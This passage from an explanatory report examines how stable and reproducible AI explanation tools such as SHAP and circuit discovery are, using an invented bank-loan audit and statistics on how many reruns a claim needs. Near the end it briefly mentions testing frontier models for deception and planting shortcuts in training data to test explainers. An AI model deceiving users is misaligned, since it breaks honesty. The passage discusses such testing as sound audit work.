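Those ratings mix two kinds of stability. Sovrano and colleagues define stability as similar inputs getting similar explanations, but they mark LIME down for its random sampling, which can also change the explanation when LIME is rerun on the same input. Their rating of SHAP is for "a fixed model and input". Hwang and colleagues found that two KernelSHAP runs on the same borrower often rank different features first, so the rating suits exact Shapley values better than KernelSHAP at ordinary settings.

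The overall scores also show how little a stability requirement may count once it is averaged with others. For Article 86, a method's score is the average of its robustness, its faithfulness and how short its explanations are. Anchor, the tool that looks for a few decisive words or features, got the lowest possible rating for stability and 3 for resistance to manipulation, which has half the weight. Its robustness is therefore

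$$\frac{1\times0.2+0.5\times0.6}{1.5}=0.33$$

The method scored 0.70 for faithfulness and 1.00 for short explanations, and averaged 0.68 overall. It ranked second of the ten methods, behind SHAP at 0.80, even though the article supposedly makes stability mandatory.

### What a standard could ask for

Technical standards may eventually fill the gap. Once the EU has officially cited a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that such standards should define reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation" rather than as identical output.

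In Bisconti and Galisai's proposal, a laboratory fixes the seeds and software versions and takes a baseline measurement. It then changes conditions in ways that reflect real use and reports how much the results vary between runs and between machines. The developer supplies a packaged copy of the test environment and lists any components that behave randomly. They leave the pass marks to standards for each sector, because a variation that is harmless in a shop's chatbot could be dangerous in a hospital.

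The procedure is meant for AI systems in general, but it works well for explainers. The fixed-seed run shows whether the written record is complete enough for someone else to repeat the work. The later runs show whether the conclusion depends on conditions that nobody meant to matter. A deterministic explainer should pass the fixed-seed run easily but could still fail when the laboratory changes the background data.

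### A ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of what anyone who publishes an attribution should report. They fill it in for an invented credit model:

| Item | What to report | Credit example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| 2 | What counts as a feature | 14 columns of data |
| 3 | Baseline or background | Training data, 1,000 rows |
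| 4 | Rule for absent features | Fill in from the background |
| 5 | Path or sampling method | Exact TreeSHAP |
| 6 | Mathematical guarantees | Seven, including that attributions add up |
| 7 | Sampling error, seeds and variance | Exact, so no sampling error |
| 8 | Result with a randomised model | Explanation almost unrelated to the original |
| 9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
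| 10 | Known weaknesses | Two income features overlap |

Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the change in the model's output when someone alters the input, so lower is better.

The example shows how easily people can overlook variation. It includes no measure of stability, although item 9 requires one. Item 7 may also be wrong, because TreeSHAP has no sampling error only if those 1,000 rows are the entire stated background.

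A second team can use the checklist to see what to rerun, but it has no pass marks for deciding whether to accept the result. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) separates controls, such as keeping records, from tests of how a system behaves. Most items on the checklist are controls. A bank could fill in every line accurately for a run that happened to give an unusual answer.

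When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey also suggest that auditors first check that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then that both use the same background and the same rule for absent features. Next, auditors should compare each method with a version of itself that uses more computation. They should report that the methods really conflict only if the disagreement remains after all these checks.

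### The 0.8 guideline

Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating circuit discovery on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and calling the circuit stable if the average overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits is above 0.8. Anyone who reports a circuit below that threshold should warn readers about it. The researchers call the threshold tentative and ask others to help improve it.

The 0.8 guideline isn't based on the consequences of a wrong conclusion or on a known error rate. In the paper's own bootstrap experiments, only one of eight combinations of task and model reached 0.8, subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The guideline is therefore demanding for circuits, but the experiments don't show that 0.8 separates reliable circuits from unreliable ones.

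The same overlap score also means different things for explanations of different sizes. Two large circuits with an overlap of 0.8 share about nine-tenths of their edges, but for lists of three features, an average of 0.8 could mean that 40% of pairs of runs differ by one feature. A bank could meet the guideline and still send a different set of reasons after many of its reruns.

Some runs can also disagree completely with the rest even when the average overlap is high. Suppose 90 of the 100 runs return one circuit and the other ten return another with no edges in common. The average overlap is about 0.82, so the result passes, even though one run in ten gives an entirely different explanation of the model. Auditors should look at the whole range of results as well as the average.

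Hwang and colleagues report the distribution of differences between reruns of SHAP, but the simulated explanations they use for comparison can't serve as pass marks.

### How many reruns a claim needs

For a loan applicant, a more useful question than average overlap is how often another run would change the main reason. Suppose the probability of a change is $p$. The chance of seeing no change in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on $p$:

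$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs with no change | Upper bound on the rate of change |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If savings comes first in 20 of 20 runs, it could still lose first place in up to about one run in seven, at 95% confidence. Getting that bound below 5% takes 59 runs with no change, or 93 runs if the auditors allow one change. They should choose between the two plans before they start.

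The auditors must also name the feature before the reruns. The run that suggested savings doesn't count, because whichever feature it ranked first would have become the claim. They shouldn't count pairs of runs as separate evidence either. Twenty runs make 190 pairs, and treating these as independent would lower the bound from 14% to a misleading 1.6%.

These figures are for one person. A bank could check a tool across all its applicants by picking 59 at random and running the tool twice on each. If the main reason never changes between the two runs, the average rate of disagreement is probably below 5%. This takes only 118 runs, but some applicants could still get a different reason every time.

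Researchers who study circuits sometimes use fewer seeds. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tests a circuit by switching off its attention heads, the units that move information between words. As a control, Xu switches off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In a small language model, switching off the four heads of one circuit cut accuracy from about 96% to about 20%, while switching off four random heads did not change accuracy.

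Xu considers one random draw enough when the control has a small effect in a consistent direction, and recommends five or more when the effect is large or surprising. That is sensible when the gap is as wide as 96% to 20%. But a single draw can't show how much the draws vary, so researchers have to run several to know whether one is enough.

Five draws are too few when the gap is narrow. A circuit no better than a random set of heads would still beat all five random sets about one time in six, and it would take 19 sets to reduce this to one in 20. Xu's rule applies only to comparisons with random sets. If a bank ran KernelSHAP five times and got the same main reason each time, the 95% upper bound on the chance of getting a different reason on another run would still be 45%.

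### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a bank refuses Ben credit and gives low savings as the main reason (the numbers here are invented). Its neural network uses 12 features and puts his risk of default at 0.41. The bank refuses anyone above 0.30, and the average for last year's 20,000 applicants is 0.18. To explain the decision, the bank used KernelSHAP with all 4,096 subsets of features and 200 randomly chosen background rows.

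The auditors write down the precise claim that, compared with last year's applicants, low savings added more to Ben's predicted risk than any other feature. They decide to rerun the tool 59 times and to accept the claim unconditionally only if savings ranks first every time, including when they vary the data and settings.

The auditors take a copy of the model so that the bank can't change it, and record the software versions, the settings and the 59 seeds, which neither the bank nor Ben controls. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) offers a good template. It describes a tool that uses language models to draft safety analyses. For every run, the tool saves its own version, the model, the temperature, the seed, the exact command and a hash of each input file. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does.

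They took such care because an early experiment showed a jump in how many safety principles their tool covered, and the jump disappeared when they repeated the experiment with deterministic settings. By default, their tool stores only hashes of its prompts and responses. A hash can show that a file has been altered but can't restore a lost one, so Ben's auditors keep the files as well.

Savings ranks first in all 59 runs, so the top feature probably changes in fewer than 5% of reruns. Loan size ranks second in 41 runs and credit history in the other 18.

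The auditors repeat the analysis with other data and settings, making three changes one at a time. Each row shows the average attributions over 59 runs.

| Version | Savings | Loan size | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.056 |
| Background from the year before | 0.084 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| Only plausible values for absent features | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.064 |
| Approved applicants only as background | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.067 |

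Savings stays first in two of the three new versions. When the auditors compare Ben only with people who got a loan, loan size comes first.

The auditors make 20 copies of the network with random weights and run the explainer on each copy's output for Ben's application. Savings ranks first for two of the copies, about as often as expected by chance with 12 features. If it had ranked first for most of them, the explainer would probably have been reacting to something unusual about Ben's savings rather than to anything the network had learned.

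They also test the network without the explainer. When they replace Ben's savings with other applicants' savings and change nothing else, his risk falls to 0.27 on average, low enough for approval. Doing the same with loan size lowers it only to 0.33.

The auditors allow the bank to tell Ben that his savings mattered most when he is compared with all applicants, but it must add that loan size mattered most when he is compared with approved applicants. Ben probably cares more about the second comparison, because he wants to be approved.

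Auditors should reject a sentence in the bank's letter that ranks loan size above credit history. Loan size is ahead by 0.004 on average over the 59 runs, with a standard error of about 0.001. But single runs often reverse the order, using the other rule for absent features also reverses it, and the gap is too small to matter to Ben. The letter should mention both features without ranking them.

If savings had come first in only 45 of the 59 runs, the auditors would have rejected the bank's single run and asked for a more precise calculation. They didn't ask the bank to retrain the network. Retraining would have been necessary only if the bank had claimed that any model trained on its data would refuse Ben for the same reason.

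### Requirements for different uses

**A reason given to an individual** should be repeatable, faithful to the model that made the decision, and specific about the comparison group. Krutský and colleagues add that people affected by a decision need explanations they can understand and act on. The bank should therefore group features that are nearly tied in importance, and check that a realistic change in the main feature would change the decision. It could test the tool on a random sample of applicants each month and do the 59 reruns only for people who appeal, so it needn't carry out Ben's full audit for every refusal.

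**A bias audit** is about groups, so a large error in one person's explanation matters less. Suppose each attribution has a sampling error of 0.02. Averaging over 2,500 people reduces it to 0.0004, but only if each person's explanation uses fresh background rows. If the auditors use the same 100 rows for everyone, the explanations share much of the error, and averaging doesn't remove it. The auditors should also test the decisions directly, for instance by changing only people's ages. That test can miss a model that uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, so they should also compare outcomes between groups.

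The EU's 2026 regulation may make bias audits hard to repeat. It lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. But they may not give other parties access to the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A second team that tries to repeat an audit two years later may find that the data has been deleted. It would be safer for that team to send its code for the organisation to run before the deletion date, and to keep the code, the random seeds and the group totals afterwards.

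**A safety claim about a frontier model** needs the most evidence, especially if the developer claims that something is absent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of the most advanced models assess and reduce systemic risks. If such a provider reports that its model never deceived anyone in 59 test conversations, the true rate of deception could still be nearly 5%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations with no deception. Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of conversation tested.

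If a claim about a model depends on a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, auditors should repeat the analysis with several autoencoders trained from different seeds. They should also tie the claim to one exact version of the model. Xu trained the same small language model six times, changing only the seed. All six models learned to find a secret code earlier in a text, but each used different attention heads. A finding about particular heads could therefore be out of date as soon as the developer trains a new model.

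### What reruns cost

Running the explanation tool 59 times on each of the 9,000 borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit study would take about two months on a single graphics processor. Running it twice on each of 59 borrowers would take about 20 minutes, so banks have little excuse for skipping that check.

When someone appeals, an exact calculation can be a better use of computation than reruns. Ben's 59 runs required about 48 million evaluations of the network. An exact calculation with all 20,000 applicants as the background would have taken 82 million, less than twice as many, and would have removed the sampling error. With 50 features instead of 12, the auditors would have to sample, but they could still use the average of their 59 runs as the explanation, since its sampling error is nearly eight times smaller than that of a single run.

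A deterministic explainer saves the cost of changing the seed, but not the cost of changing the background data, the settings or the examples.

### Stable tools that are wrong

Any stability threshold rewards tools for giving the same answer, right or wrong. In the extreme case, a program that outputs "savings" for every applicant would pass all 59 reruns with perfect overlap. It would fail the test with randomised models, because it would also output "savings" for all 20 of them.

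Real tools can show a milder version of the problem. Méloux and colleagues tried seven versions of circuit discovery on Llama Instruct. The circuits for subject-verb agreement were fairly consistent, with an average overlap of about 0.71 with the most typical circuit, compared with 0.31 for the Greater-Than task. But the agreement circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about 75% of prompts, while most of the Greater-Than circuits did so on about 20%. An auditor who looked only at overlap would have preferred the agreement circuits, even though they matched the model's answers less often.

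Auditors should test faithfulness before they consider stability. They shouldn't average the two, as Sovrano and colleagues do, because a good result on one could then make up for a bad result on the other. Faithfulness is harder to measure than stability. Sarpong and Commey describe research in which the method that came first on one measure of faithfulness often came last on another, so a score on one measure isn't enough.

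Researchers have developed a more convincing test for text classifiers. They plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label, and confirm that the trained model relies on it. Then they check whether the explainer ranks that word near the top. Before approving an explainer for banks, a regulator could run the same test on a credit model trained to rely on a meaningless code in the application form. If the explainer gives savings as the main reason when the code decided the outcome, the regulator should reject the explainer, even if it gives the same answer every time.
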